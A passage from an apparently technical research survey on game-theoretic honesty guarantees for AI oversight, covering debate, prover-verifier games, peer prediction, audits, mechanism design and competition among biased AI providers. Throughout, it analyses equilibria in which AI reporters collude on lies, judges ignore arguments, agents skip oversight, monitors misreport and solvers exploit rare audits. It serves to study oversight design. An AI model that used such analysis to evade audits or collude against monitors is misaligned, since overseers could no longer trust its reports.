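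### Judges that ignore the arguments

Suppose a judge model earns 1 for each correct verdict. It can either weigh the arguments, which always leads it to the right verdict, or reject every answer without reading the debate. The table gives Alice's payoff, then the judge's. Bob earns 1 minus Alice's payoff.

| | Judge weighs the arguments | Judge always rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice answers correctly** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
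| **Alice answers wrongly** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

If Alice is always wrong and the judge always rejects her answers, the judge is right every time and Alice loses whatever she says. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium with $H=0$, yet a developer who monitored only the judge's accuracy would see a perfect score.

This pattern also appears in *cheap talk*, messages that don't directly affect payoffs or commit the sender to anything. Every cheap-talk game has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the receiver ignores the messages because they carry no information, and the sender has no reason to make them informative because the receiver ignores them. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) notes that these games can also have equilibria with precise or vague language, and that a major question is which equilibrium, if any, learners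 will reach.

Sharing a reward makes talk more useful but does not remove babbling equilibria. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), cheap talk helped trained agents negotiate when they were prosocial, but not when they were self-interested. The self-interested agents learned to negotiate fairly when messages were verifiable and binding.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained a GPT-4o-mini judge to decide whether Python programs met their specifications, with GPT-4o models arguing about the programs. The judge drifted towards rejecting everything. In debate, it initially accepted too few programs, and fine-tuning made this worse because the training data included only transcripts with a correct verdict. Replacing some of the judge's verdicts with the true answer during training largely fixed the problem. The same drift occurred when the judge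 worked alone, so the training method, rather than the debaters' incentives, was at least partly to blame. Still, the result shows that a learned judge can move towards a policy under which arguments hardly matter.

### An AI system and an overseer with the same reward

Dishonest equilibria may not need a conflict of interest. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a setting where there need not be one. At each step, an AI agent either acts alone or asks for oversight, while an overseer either trusts the agent or checks its action. The overseer can step in only if the agent has asked.

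Suppose the agent is about to do something that causes harm worth 10, and asking and checking cost 1 each. If both players receive the same reward, the rules give this table:

| | Overseer trusts | Overseer checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts alone** | −10 | −11 |
| **Agent asks** | −11 | −2 |

The best outcome is for the agent to ask and the overseer to check. But it is also a Nash equilibrium for the agent to act alone and the overseer to trust it, since the agent gains nothing by asking if the overseer doesn't check, and the overseer gains nothing by checking if the agent doesn't ask. Raising the harm from 10 to 1,000 lowers the payoff of this equilibrium but doesn't remove it.

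Overman and Bayati prove that, with a shared reward of this type, there is a safe joint policy that uses as little oversight as possible, and that neither player gains by switching to another safe policy. They also draw on earlier results showing that independent learners in such games converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Neither result guarantees that the learners will reach the safe policy. In Overman and Bayati's experiments, though, two 30-billion-parameter models, trained separately on tasks such as granting access to a smart lock, learned to ask and check at risky moments and mostly did neither at other times.

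### Rewards for agreement

Output agreement pays agents in full even if they all give the same report on every task. The *Correlated Agreement* mechanism, a peer prediction scheme, makes this strategy unprofitable. It pays an agent 1 for matching its partner's report on the same task and subtracts 1 for matching the partner's report on the previous task. Agents who always say "yes" match on both and earn nothing.

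Suppose two agents each observe "yes" or "no" equally often and observe the same thing on 80% of tasks. If both report truthfully, they match on the same task 80% of the time and match the previous report 50% of the time, so each earns 0.3 per task on average. The full table, in which both agents always earn the same, is:

| | Truth | Opposite of the truth | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truth** | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
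| **Opposite of the truth** | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Always "yes"** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) shows that when agents use the same strategy on every task, the mechanism has three types of equilibrium: both agents tell the truth, both reverse it, or both give reports that don't depend on what they saw. Reversed reports have $H=0$, so by (25) there is no positive bound.

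If payments depend only on the reports, no payment formula can remove the uninformative equilibria. The finite game in which agents choose reports without observing anything has a Nash equilibrium. If all agents draw their reports from this equilibrium and ignore their observations, the others' reports are unrelated to what any one agent has seen, so no agent can earn more by using its own observation. When "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be true, half of the reports in this equilibrium are wrong, so such a payment rule cannot guarantee better accuracy than a coin flip. Debate with a fixed judge can do better because the verdict depends on a claim that the judge checks.

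Feng and colleagues prove a related result, that low regret is not enough to make learning agents honest. For any mechanism that bases its payments on a fixed number of recent reports, there are learning algorithms with vanishing regret under which the agents never converge to the truth. In the proof, the agents choose a sequence of reports once they know the mechanism, then follow it whatever they observe.

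### Prover-verifier games and the order of moves

In a prover-verifier game, a verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while a stronger prover tries to make it answer "yes" whatever the truth is. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced these games and found that the order of moves determines whether bad equilibria exist.

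One of their examples shows this well. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and a proof exists only when the answer is "yes". The prover either sends the proof when there is one or always sends the same empty message. The table gives the share of questions on which the verifier says "yes", which is what the prover wants, and then the verifier's accuracy. (The original example uses logarithmic losses.)

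| | Says "yes" only with a proof | Always says "no" | Always says "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sends a proof if there is one** | 1/2, 1 | 0, 1/2 | 1, 1/2 |
| **Always sends the empty message** | 0, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 | 1, 1/2 |

If both players choose at the same time, the top left cell is a Nash equilibrium, but so is the case where the prover sends an empty message and the verifier always answers "no". The verifier can learn nothing from an empty message, and the prover gains nothing by sending proofs to a verifier that ignores them. If $H$ is the share of correct verdicts, the bound is at most 1/2.

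If the verifier commits first, the bad equilibria disappear. When the verifier demands proof, the prover's best response is to supply it, which gives an accuracy of 1, while the verifier's other two policies give 1/2. If the prover commits first, the result is bad under the original losses. A prover that reveals the answer leads the verifier to say "no" with certainty on half of the questions, which gives the prover an infinite loss. The prover does better by sending the empty message and leaving the verifier to guess. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

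The paper compares eight arrangements, which differ in who commits first and when the players see the question. Every equilibrium gives a complete and sound protocol in only two of them, and in both the verifier commits first and sees the question afterwards. A verifier that sees the question before choosing its policy can choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right, and never learn to check anything.

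Two later papers on the game prove their guarantees for equilibria in which the verifier still commits first. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applies the game to language models, with one helpful prover and one "sneaky" prover that argues for wrong solutions. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form the verifier can check. As with prover-estimator debate, these guarantees cover far fewer outcomes than a bound over every CCE would.

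Hammond and Adam-Day point out that the result of Anil and colleagues assumes a verifier that never makes mistakes. If it can make mistakes, an equilibrium with the verifier as leader may not be a valid protocol, and a valid protocol may not be an equilibrium. Their example of an invalid equilibrium overlooks a better reply for the prover, but the problem is real, because maximising average accuracy can favour an invalid protocol. A verifier that is right on 99% of questions and always accepts a false claim on the other 1% has higher average accuracy than one with a 60% chance of being right on every question. Only the 60% verifier forms a valid protocol, because it does better than guessing on each question.

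To fix this, they score the verifier on its worst question instead of its average over questions. Its loss is its highest error rate on any question whose answer is "yes" plus its highest error rate on any question whose answer is "no". A pair of policies is then a valid protocol exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium with the verifier as leader. They extend this result to two provers who share a reward and agree on a plan in advance, but whom the verifier questions separately. The shared reward doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the guarantee treats the provers as a single opponent and requires the verifier to withstand any plan they could make.

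### Arguments with misleading rebuttals

Most forms of debate reward the debaters once, at the end. Demski proposes a different scheme in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. After each turn, the judge assumes that nobody will rebut the new statement and decides whether it defeats the previous one. A debater earns 1 for a convincing rebuttal and loses 2 if the opponent convincingly rebuts them. Conceding earns 0. The debate ends when nobody has more to say, or at random.

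The payoffs are not zero-sum because Demski wants a beaten debater to give up. Suppose a debater gives a false rebuttal that the opponent can defeat, and the debate ends with probability $p$ before the opponent replies. With a penalty of 2 for being rebutted, the false rebuttal earns $1-2(1-p)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. With a penalty of 1, it would earn $p$ on average, so trying for the last word would always be worthwhile. If every dishonest argument has a rebuttal that convinces the judge, and honest arguments have none, honest play is an equilibrium.

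But honest arguments may also have rebuttals that are misleading and still convince the judge. Suppose that Alice opens with either the truth or a lie, and that if Bob exposes the lie, she always has a misleading reply. Bob then concedes. Ignoring the small chance that the debate ends early, the payoffs are:

| | Bob exposes lies | Bob always concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice tells the truth** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
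| **Alice lies and defends the lie** | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

When Bob exposes the lie, he earns 1 and Alice loses 2. When she replies, she earns 1 and he loses 2, so each ends up at −1. In an honest equilibrium, Alice tells the truth and Bob would expose a lie. But it is also an equilibrium for Alice to lie and Bob to concede. A developer would have trouble telling the two apart, because both debates end immediately with a concession and payoffs of 0.

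Demski acknowledges that the game may have many equilibria. After discussion in the comments, he concedes that he has little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scores. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one under any scoring rule. Zero-sum scores would at least give Bob a reason to keep objecting.

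### Whether training would choose the honest equilibrium

A dishonest equilibrium does no harm if training never reaches it. The two main reasons to hope for this are that honest equilibria may yield higher rewards and may be easier to find.

Researchers have worked out the first reason in most detail for peer prediction. Kong and colleagues classify all equilibria of the basic mechanism when agents observe one of two signals. They then choose the scoring formula that maximizes the payoff gap between truth-telling and the other informative equilibria. When the mechanism doesn't know the agents' shared prior beliefs, relabelling still prevents truth-telling from paying strictly more than every other equilibrium. But *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* gives a mechanism in which truth-telling pays as much as any relabelling equilibrium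 and strictly more than every other symmetric one. Under the mechanism in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), agents who all give the same uninformative report earn zero, less than they would earn by telling the truth. But an agent who expects later reports to be uninformative still does best to give an uninformative report too, even if someone reported honestly earlier.

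If the agents could choose an equilibrium together, they would choose the one with higher rewards. But models that learn separately each respond to what the others are doing now. Suppose two AI reviewers can each report a subtle flaw in a program or approve the program. Each gets a reward of 3 if both report the flaw, but a reviewer who reports it alone looks mistaken and gets 0. Approving always gets 2. Both reviewers get more in the honest equilibrium, but a reviewer whose partner is equally likely to report or approve would average 1.5 by reporting and get 2 by approving. Reporting is better only if the partner reports with a probability above 2/3.

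Approval is the *risk-dominant* equilibrium here, meaning it has the higher expected payoff against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. According to Garrido-Merchán, noisy learners who train independently tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium over the one with the highest payoff. Anyone arguing from payoffs therefore has to consider the payoff of honesty against a partner who is still learning, as well as its payoff once everyone is honest.

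The second reason, that honesty is easier to find, is more promising for language models. In economists' cheap-talk games, words have no meaning until the players give them one, whereas language models start with words that already have meanings and with a tendency to mostly tell the truth. When Qiu and colleagues trained ordinary Llama models on peer prediction scores, the training hardly changed them, as one would expect if truth was already the shared convention. But the pressure to match other models' answers could also preserve a lie that most of the models already shared.

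Demski offers a rough condition for when exposing a lie is worthwhile in his own game. A debater who has caught a lie gains 1 by exposing it but risks losing 2 to a misleading reply, so the exposure must be more than twice as likely to succeed as the reply. If the judge accepts the exposure 80% of the time, the misleading reply must work less than 40% of the time. He notes that lies vary in difficulty, so a general argument would have to compare the easiest lie with the hardest true rebuttal.

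A few theorems analyze the learning process. Anil and colleagues prove that in a version of their proof game, gradient descent finds the good protocol whenever the prover starts by sending every message with positive probability. The prover sometimes sends a real proof, so the verifier learns to trust it, and the prover then learns to send it more often. This works because the prover cannot fake a proof. But if the prover takes into account how the verifier will respond to its changes, gradient descent leads to empty messages instead.

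Anil and colleagues also tried the game on images, where the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign but could see only part of each image. They then froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages to fool it. When the verifier classified the plus as blue, it was still right 99% of the time, while a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover was never right. This result is the best of four runs, and they chose the best checkpoint because performance fluctuated throughout training.

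For peer prediction, Feng and colleagues prove that two agents learn to use their observations under the Correlated Agreement mechanism. The agents must choose among strategies by a fixed rule based on past payoffs, such as exponential weights with a constant learning rate. Their observations must also agree more often than not, in a specific sense, and be independent from task to task. The total that an agent could have earned by always giving the same report then stays between −1 and 1, while the totals for truth and its reverse add up to zero. One of these two is therefore never far behind the constant reports. Once both agents have done well with the same one, they use it more often, which makes it pay even more. (The current version of the theorem adds a condition to correct an error in the original.)

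But the agents may converge on reporting the reverse of the truth. Feng and colleagues count this as success, because it can be distinguished from truthful reporting only with outside information, such as which answer is more common. With many agents in separate pairs, some pairs may settle on the truth and others on its reverse. The theorem rules out babbling for these learners but gives no positive lower bound on honesty.

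A selection argument strong enough for a safety case would have to show that training that starts from the models and learning rules developers actually use reaches an honest equilibrium with high probability, and that the models stay there as they get better at finding lies. It would also give a different assurance from a dual certificate. Average honesty across training runs can be 95% even if the models always lie in 5% of runs, whereas a certificate for 95% limits dishonesty to 5% in every no-regret run.

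## Audits, penalties and competition that remove dishonest equilibria

All-lie is an equilibrium of the two-reporter game because a reporter who tells the truth while the other lies is worse off for it. The most direct way to change this is to find out the true answers to some of the questions and pay the reporters based on whether they gave those answers.

### The audited two-reporter game

Suppose developers audit a random fraction $a$ of questions, for example by paying experts to work out the answer. On an audited question, a truthful reporter earns 1 and a liar earns $-P$, whatever the other reporter said. On the rest, each reporter still earns 1 if the reports match and 0 otherwise. The reporters can't tell in advance which questions the developers will audit, so their average payoffs are:

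| | Second reporter: truth | Second reporter: lie |
|---|---|---|
| **First reporter: truth** | $1,\ 1$ | $a,\ -aP$ |
| **First reporter: lie** | $-aP,\ a$ | $1-a-aP,\ 1-a-aP$ |

If both lie, a reporter who switches alone to the truth gains

$$\gamma \;=\; a-(1-a-aP)\;=\;a(2+P)-1. \qquad (26)$$

If the other reporter is truthful, the gain is $1+aP$, which is at least as large. So when $\gamma$ is positive, truth is strictly dominant, and $\gamma$ is the margin. Let $H$ be the share of truthful reports. The two reporters' gains from switching to truth then add up to at least $2\gamma(1-H)$. A weight of $1/(2\gamma)$ on each reporter's truthful strategy is therefore a certificate for full honesty, and in every ε-CCE

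$$\mathbb{E}[H]\;\ge\;1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}. \qquad (27)$$

The bound is exact for $\varepsilon\le\gamma$, since the reporters can both lie on a fraction $\varepsilon/\gamma$ of occasions and tell the truth otherwise.

A certificate exists exactly when $a$ exceeds $1/(2+P)$. At or below that rate, every reporter lying is still a Nash equilibrium, so the best bound is zero. With no penalty, auditing 75% of questions gives a margin of 0.5 and a bound of $1-2\varepsilon$. Auditing 60% gives a margin of 0.2 and a bound of $1-5\varepsilon$. At 51%, every exact equilibrium is still fully honest, but the margin is only 0.02, so allowing each reporter a regret of 0.02 reduces the bound to zero.

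Penalties can replace most of the audits. With $P=8$, auditing 15% of questions gives the same margin of 0.5 as auditing 75% with no penalty. But rare, large penalties make rewards noisy. When both reporters lie, the standard deviation of a liar's reward is about 0.43 per question in the 75% design and 3.2 in the 15% design. The 15% design therefore needs about 55 times as many questions to measure the average reward with the same precision. This makes it harder for a model to learn that lying earns less reward than honesty, and for developers to check that regret is low.

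Audits need a minimum rate only because the protocol rewards agreement. If models received a fixed reward on unaudited questions instead, a model that dropped a lie would always gain $a(1+P)$, which is positive for any audit rate above zero. In the 15% design, the margin would rise from 0.5 to 1.35. Developers may still want to reward agreement, because it gives the models some feedback on every question and adds to the gain from telling the truth once most reports are truthful.

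### When the audit is wrong

Suppose an audit catches a fraction $\tau$ of lies and wrongly fails a fraction $\phi$ of truthful reports. On an audited question a liar then earns $1-\tau(1+P)$ on average, and a truthful reporter earns $1-\phi(1+P)$. The margin becomes

$$\gamma\;=\;a(\tau-\phi)(1+P)-(1-a), \qquad (28)$$

which equals (26) when the audit is perfect. The table shows what happens if the audit errs 10% of the time in each direction, and the error rate at which the margin reaches zero.

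| Audit rate | Penalty | Bound, perfect audit | Margin, 10% error | Bound, 10% error | Error rate that removes the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | $1-2\varepsilon$ | 0.35 | $1-2.9\varepsilon$ | 33% |
| 60% | 0 | $1-5\varepsilon$ | 0.08 | $1-12.5\varepsilon$ | 17% |
| 15% | 8 | $1-2\varepsilon$ | 0.23 | $1-4.3\varepsilon$ | 19% |

The first and third designs are equally good with a perfect audit, but errors do more harm in the third, because a mistaken verdict there leads to a loss of nine points instead of one.

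All of this assumes that the experts' errors are random. If the experts are instead always wrong about some recognisable kind of question, then $\tau=0$ and $\phi=1$ for those questions, and the same condition that made honesty strictly dominant, $a>1/(2+P)$, now makes lying strictly dominant. If 5% of questions are of this kind and the models can recognise them, honesty is at most 95% in every exact equilibrium, and a larger penalty only strengthens the incentive to repeat the experts' mistake.

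Questions that nobody can audit cause a milder version of the problem. Models that recognise these questions can lie on all of them without penalty, so if they make up 20% of the total, no lower bound on honesty above 80% holds. Developers therefore can't audit only the easy questions and assume the result applies to the hard ones. They have to audit each recognisable kind of question often enough to deter lying, including the kinds that made them want an oversight protocol.

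### When the auditor has incentives too

So far the audit rate has been fixed. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a game where the auditor is a model that also learns from rewards. They start from Gary Becker's economic theory of crime, in which offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the chance of detection and the punishment.

A solver gains $\Omega$ from a misaligned answer, such as a persuasive wrong one, but loses $R$ if the auditor checks it. The auditor earns $C$ for catching a misaligned answer, pays $K$ for every audit, and pays a further $F$ if the answer was fine. Assume that $R>\Omega$ and $C>K$. If the solver always behaved well, the auditor would stop auditing, and the solver would then do better by misbehaving. The only Nash equilibrium is mixed:

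$$\text{audit rate}=\frac{\Omega}{R},\qquad \text{share of aligned answers}=\frac{C-K}{C+F}. \qquad (29)$$

The penalty $R$ doesn't appear in the second formula, so doubling it leaves the solver's behaviour unchanged and only halves the audit rate. With $C=5$ and $K=F=1$, a third of answers are misaligned. Raising $C$, the auditor's reward for a catch, to 20 brings the aligned share to about 90%, and raising it to about 200 brings the share to 99%.

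The same figure holds in every CCE because the mixed equilibrium is the only one. Each player has two strategies, which gives four equilibrium conditions, and these form a cycle of inequalities that can hold only if all four are equalities. No certificate can therefore prove more than the share in (29).

A simple remedy is to have a program, rather than the auditor, decide which answers to audit. If the program selects answers at random at a fixed rate above $\Omega/R$, good behaviour is strictly dominant for the solver, as in the two-reporter game. The auditor then needs incentives only to check accurately. Accuracy still matters because, in an extended version of the model, the solver's incentive to behave shrinks in proportion to $\tau-\phi$, as in (28).

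Agarwal and colleagues instead keep changing the rewards during training. They want the solver to behave well with few audits. No fixed rewards of this kind make that an equilibrium, so a controller adjusts the rewards to hold the models near it. They tested this with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model. One wrote a program or declined, and the other wrote a test intended to expose a bug. On held-out tasks, wrong programs fell from 62% of all responses to 29%, while two versions with fixed rewards ended at about 60%. On a separate benchmark, the rate was 57%, compared with 84% for a fixed reward based on correctness, but the model also declined more often and solved fewer tasks overall. These results, from one training run per method, are evidence that adaptive rewards can help, but a bound over equilibria would not apply because the game keeps changing.

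### Full implementation

Economists have long studied how to design games without bad equilibria. *Partial implementation* requires that a good equilibrium exist, and *full implementation* also requires that every equilibrium be good. In their survey of the field, Maskin and Sjöström define full implementation as requiring the set of equilibrium outcomes to coincide with the set of desired outcomes in every state of the world. Jackson's *A crash course in implementation theory* (2001) is a short introduction that covers both the basic results and the open questions.

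Eric Maskin proved the central theorem in 1977. Full implementation in Nash equilibrium requires a property now called Maskin monotonicity, as Marginal Revolution's *Eric Maskin, Nobel Laureate* (2007) reports. Suppose the goal selects an outcome in one state, and in a second state no player prefers any alternative to it that they didn't already prefer in the first. The goal must then select that outcome in the second state too. Otherwise the equilibrium that produces it in the first state would still be an equilibrium in the second, where the outcome is wrong. Monotonicity is sufficient when there are at least three players and the goal also satisfies *no veto power*, meaning it always selects an outcome that all players, or all but one, rank first.

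This gives a more general reason why changing the formula can't fix rewards for agreement. Reporters who care only about their reward have the same preferences whether the true answer is yes or no, but the designer wants a different verdict in each case, so monotonicity fails. An audit can make reporters' preferences depend on the true answer, because a reward that depends on the audit finding "yes" is worth more to them when the answer is yes.

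Researchers have extended Maskin's result to Bayesian Nash equilibria, for players with private information. Moore and Repullo (1988) use games with up to three stages and subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which players must respond optimally even in situations that never arise. In many economic settings, these games can implement almost any goal, even a non-monotonic one, often with only two players. But adding stages doesn't help when reporters have the same preferences in every state, because the game is then the same in every state too. Results that rely on refinements such as subgame perfection can also be fragile, since a little uncertainty about the state can bring back equilibria far from the goal.

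None of these theorems covers CCEs, and some of their constructions would make little sense for learning systems. Many use an "integer game", in which players who disagree compete to name the largest number. Economists use this game to eliminate unwanted equilibria because it has no equilibrium of its own, but a learner in it would keep naming larger numbers. Truth is strictly dominant in the audited two-reporter game, so it fully implements honesty under every equilibrium concept discussed so far without needing an integer game.

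### Mechanism design for AI agents

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply mechanism design to AI agents whose preferences and abilities the designer doesn't know. An agent can hide an ability by doing badly on a test, but can't fake one it lacks. They prove a revelation principle for this setting. Any equilibrium outcome of a mechanism is also an equilibrium outcome of a direct mechanism, where agents report their preferences, abilities and beliefs, receive recommended actions, and do best by reporting honestly and obeying.

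Under the revelation principle, a designer looking for one good equilibrium can consider only direct mechanisms. But the direct mechanism may have dishonest equilibria that the original one lacked, so the principle doesn't help to rule them out. Bergemann and colleagues mostly study partial implementation. They leave robust full implementation for future work and suggest that full implementation could help deter collusion.

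Their peer-scoring example shows what is at stake. Two agents each see a high or a low signal. Half of the time both signals are high, and the human wants both agents to take action 1. Otherwise one agent, chosen at random, sees a low signal, and the human wants action 0 from both. Each agent would rather take action 1, so the mechanism cancels this preference, enforces the action that the reports call for, and pays each agent in proportion to a score:

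| | Partner reports high | Partner reports low |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports high** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Agent reports low** | 1 | −1 |

If the partner is truthful, telling the truth raises an agent's expected score by 2/9 whichever signal it saw, and the human always gets the right action. But it is also a Nash equilibrium for one agent always to report high and the other always to report low, because each row of the table shows that an agent scores better by reporting the opposite of what its partner always reports. The agents then always take action 0, which is right only half of the time, so no certificate can guarantee a higher rate.

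Another of their examples does have a unique Nash equilibrium. Two agents know the right action but are biased in different directions, and the designer makes their rewards depend on the difference between their actions. If the biases are $b$ and $-b$, the published formula simplifies to a penalty of $k$ times the squared difference. Each agent also loses the squared distance between its action and the one it prefers. At the Nash equilibrium, each agent's action is $b/(1+2k)$ away from the right one, so the designer can make the error as small as desired by increasing $k$.

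A bound over CCEs fails here. Suppose both agents add the same random shift to their equilibrium actions, $+t$ or $-t$ with equal probability. The shift lowers each agent's payoff by $t^2$ on average. An agent that stuck to its equilibrium action would avoid this loss but lose $kt^2$ from the extra disagreement, and no other fixed action would do better. If $k\ge1$, the shifted actions therefore form a CCE for every $t$, and the errors can be as large as the action range allows. They don't form a correlated equilibrium, because an agent that knew the current shift would gain by moving part of the way back. Gradient learners would make that move, but low regret alone doesn't guarantee that agents will.

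In the last example, a weak AI monitor can see a stronger system's bias but can't do the task itself. The monitor reports the bias, and its report selects a reward schedule for the stronger system that exactly cancels the reported bias. A monitor with its own bias could gain by misreporting, because the stronger system would then do what the monitor prefers. To prevent this, each schedule includes two extreme actions that are attractive to the stronger system only if the monitor has misreported. If the monitor's bias is within a known limit, it would lose more from these actions than it could gain by misreporting. Its only best choice is then to report truthfully, and the stronger system takes the right action.

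This argument assumes that the stronger system responds optimally to every schedule, including ones the monitor never picks. If strategies are whole policies, there are other Nash equilibria, including some in which the stronger system responds optimally to a certain misreport but takes an extreme action under every other schedule. The monitor then stays with the misreport, and the stronger system loses nothing because the other schedules never come up. Developers could remove these equilibria by sometimes choosing the schedule at random during training. The stronger system would then lose by responding badly to any schedule, and once it responds well to all of them, the monitor loses by misreporting. With a finite number of possible biases, this rules out misreporting in every exact CCE.

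### Competition between differently misaligned systems

Audits require someone to find out the truth. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user can instead get honest advice by consulting several AI providers with different biases. Their example is a doctor who consults several medical models, each with an objective that combines good treatment with a bias towards one company's drugs. If every company has a model, these biases can cancel out.

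Let $u(d,y)$ be the user's utility from decision $d$ when the state of the world is $y$, and let $U_i(d,y)$ be provider $i$'s. The main assumption is that some non-negative weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, and some constant $c$, satisfy

$$\Big|\sum_i w_iU_i(d,y)+c-u(d,y)\Big|\;\le\;\zeta\qquad\text{for every } d \text{ and } y.$$

In other words, the user's utility lies within $\zeta$ of the convex hull of the providers' utilities, apart from a constant, but no single provider's utility has to be close to the user's. The providers first commit to their policies. The user then sees these policies, questions the models and makes the best decision. Collina and colleagues prove that if a perfectly aligned model could teach the user the best decision, then the user gets at least $u^*-2\zeta$ in *every* Nash equilibrium among the providers, where $u^*$ is the user's utility with such a model.

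The proof has the form of a dual certificate. Each provider considers the same deviation, which is to adopt the policy of a perfectly aligned model. The user then makes the best decision whichever provider deviates. Weighting each provider's gain by $w_i$ and adding up turns the providers' payoffs into the user's utility, with an error of at most $\zeta$ before the deviation and $\zeta$ after it. The deviation is fixed in advance and the inequality holds for every combination of policies, so the same steps cover every ε-CCE:

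$$\mathbb{E}[u]\;\ge\;u^*-2\zeta-\varepsilon. \qquad (30)$$

If utility is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, this bounds how often the user decides correctly. The total weight is only 1, compared with 256 in the prover-estimator debate example, so small regrets weaken the bound only slightly.

In one of their examples, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer about a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and the lawyer always wants an acquittal, but both care somewhat about the right verdict, and their utilities add up to the judge's. If each chooses what to reveal as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing and the lawyer reveals just enough to win an acquittal in half of the guilty cases. The judge is then right two thirds of the time, the same as if he convicted everyone. When the prosecutor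 and lawyer take each other into account, the judge is right in every Nash equilibrium. Since both weights are 1 here, accuracy in an ε-CCE is at least $1-2\varepsilon$, the same bound as in debate with a perfect judge.

Two further versions of the theorem also cover every Nash equilibrium. In the first, the user reports beliefs honestly and usually, but not always, picks the option that looks best. In the second, the user evaluates all the models and then consults only the best one. Extending the second version to CCEs would need some care, because a provider that switches to the aligned policy may tie with another, and then the user might not choose it.

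The experiments mostly test the convex-hull assumption. Collina and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under 100 rewordings of one prompt, and compared the ratings with those from the original prompt. The best non-negative combination of the reworded versions' ratings had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. The reduction was about 75% when the target was average human film ratings, although a simple average of the models did worse than the best single model. Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria in small games where the user chose one of up to six providers to consult. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical bound and in a few cases equalled it.

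The guarantee holds only if the user knows how every model behaves and draws the right conclusions from what they say. It would fail with a learned judge that ignores the arguments. The assumption about biases is also hard to meet when models resemble one another, because a bias they all share does not average out, however many models the user consults. If each model's utility instead equals the user's plus independent noise, a theorem in the paper gives a number of models that is enough for the noise to average out. With ten decisions, ten states and $\zeta=0.05$, about 2,000 models suffice with 99% probability.

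## Whether trained models meet the low-regret condition

The honesty bounds are useful only if the debaters' regret is low. No published debate experiment appears to report regret, so the case for low regret rests on theory and on indirect signs from training runs.

### Which regret matters

The certificate for ordinary debate involves only two regrets. One is how much more often Alice would have won by always playing her honest policy against the Bobs she met. The other is the same quantity for Bob, using his honest policy against the Alices he met.

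The honest policy also has to be one that the model could have played. Suppose no setting of a network's weights answers more than 80% of the questions correctly. We can still imagine a policy that answers all of them and ask how much it would have earned, but nothing in training pushes regret against that policy towards zero. The useful comparison is with the most honest policy the network can represent. If that policy is right on a share $A$ of questions and wins with probability at least $c$ when it is right, the derivation of (18) gives

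$$\mathbb{E}[H]\;\ge\;\frac{Ac-s-R_A-R_B}{1-s}, \qquad (31)$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the debaters' regrets against their honest policies. With a perfect judge and $A=0.8$, the guarantee is 80% minus the two regrets, however long training lasts.

### How fast regret can fall

With $N$ strategies, payoffs between 0 and 1, and $T$ rounds, the lowest regret that a learner can guarantee against every opponent is of order $\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies this rate to games played in language. If a strategy is an $n$-bit response, then $N=2^n$, and the paper puts $n$ in the hundreds or thousands. For $n=1{,}000$, $\ln N$ is about 693. The table shows how many rounds three of the earlier bounds would then require, ignoring constant factors. The last two rows use $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, and the last also assumes that condition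 (21) holds with $\eta=0$.

| Protocol | Allowed error | Rounds before the bound exceeds zero | Rounds for 99% honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, perfect judge | $2\varepsilon$ | 2,800 | 28 million |
| Debate with limited sensitivity | $128\varepsilon$ | 11 million | 110 billion |
| Prover-estimator debate | $512\varepsilon$ | 180 million | 1.8 trillion |

These figures assume that the debaters face a single question repeatedly. For $Q$ unrelated questions there are $2^{nQ}$ possible policies, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to $Q$, and each question needs as many rounds as it would alone. Training can need fewer rounds per question only if what a model learns on one question carries over to others.

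The rate also assumes the learner finds out after each round what every other response would have earned. Reinforcement learning gives a reward only for the responses the model produced. With only this feedback, the regret a learner can guarantee is of order $\sqrt{N/T}$, which is useless when $N$ is $2^{1000}$.

The picture improves a great deal if we ask only for low regret against the honest strategy. Exponential weights doesn't have to start from even odds. If it gives the honest strategy an initial probability of $p$, a standard bound on its regret against that strategy is of order

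$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{T}}. \qquad (32)$$

Equal odds mean $p=1/N$, which gives the usual rate. If a language model produces the honest response once in a thousand tries, $\ln(1/p)\approx 6.9$, and every figure in the table is divided by 100. If it is honest half the time, the figures are divided by 1,000. Pretraining could therefore make low regret against honesty far easier to reach than low regret against every alternative. This is an argument by analogy, because gradient training on sampled responses is not exponential weights with full information, and no comparable theorem seems to exist for gradient training.

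Standard convergence results for reinforcement learning don't show that trained models meet the condition either, because they assume a fixed environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that a learner faces a fixed environment only while its opponents are frozen. In a debate run, Alice's rewards change whenever Bob learns something.

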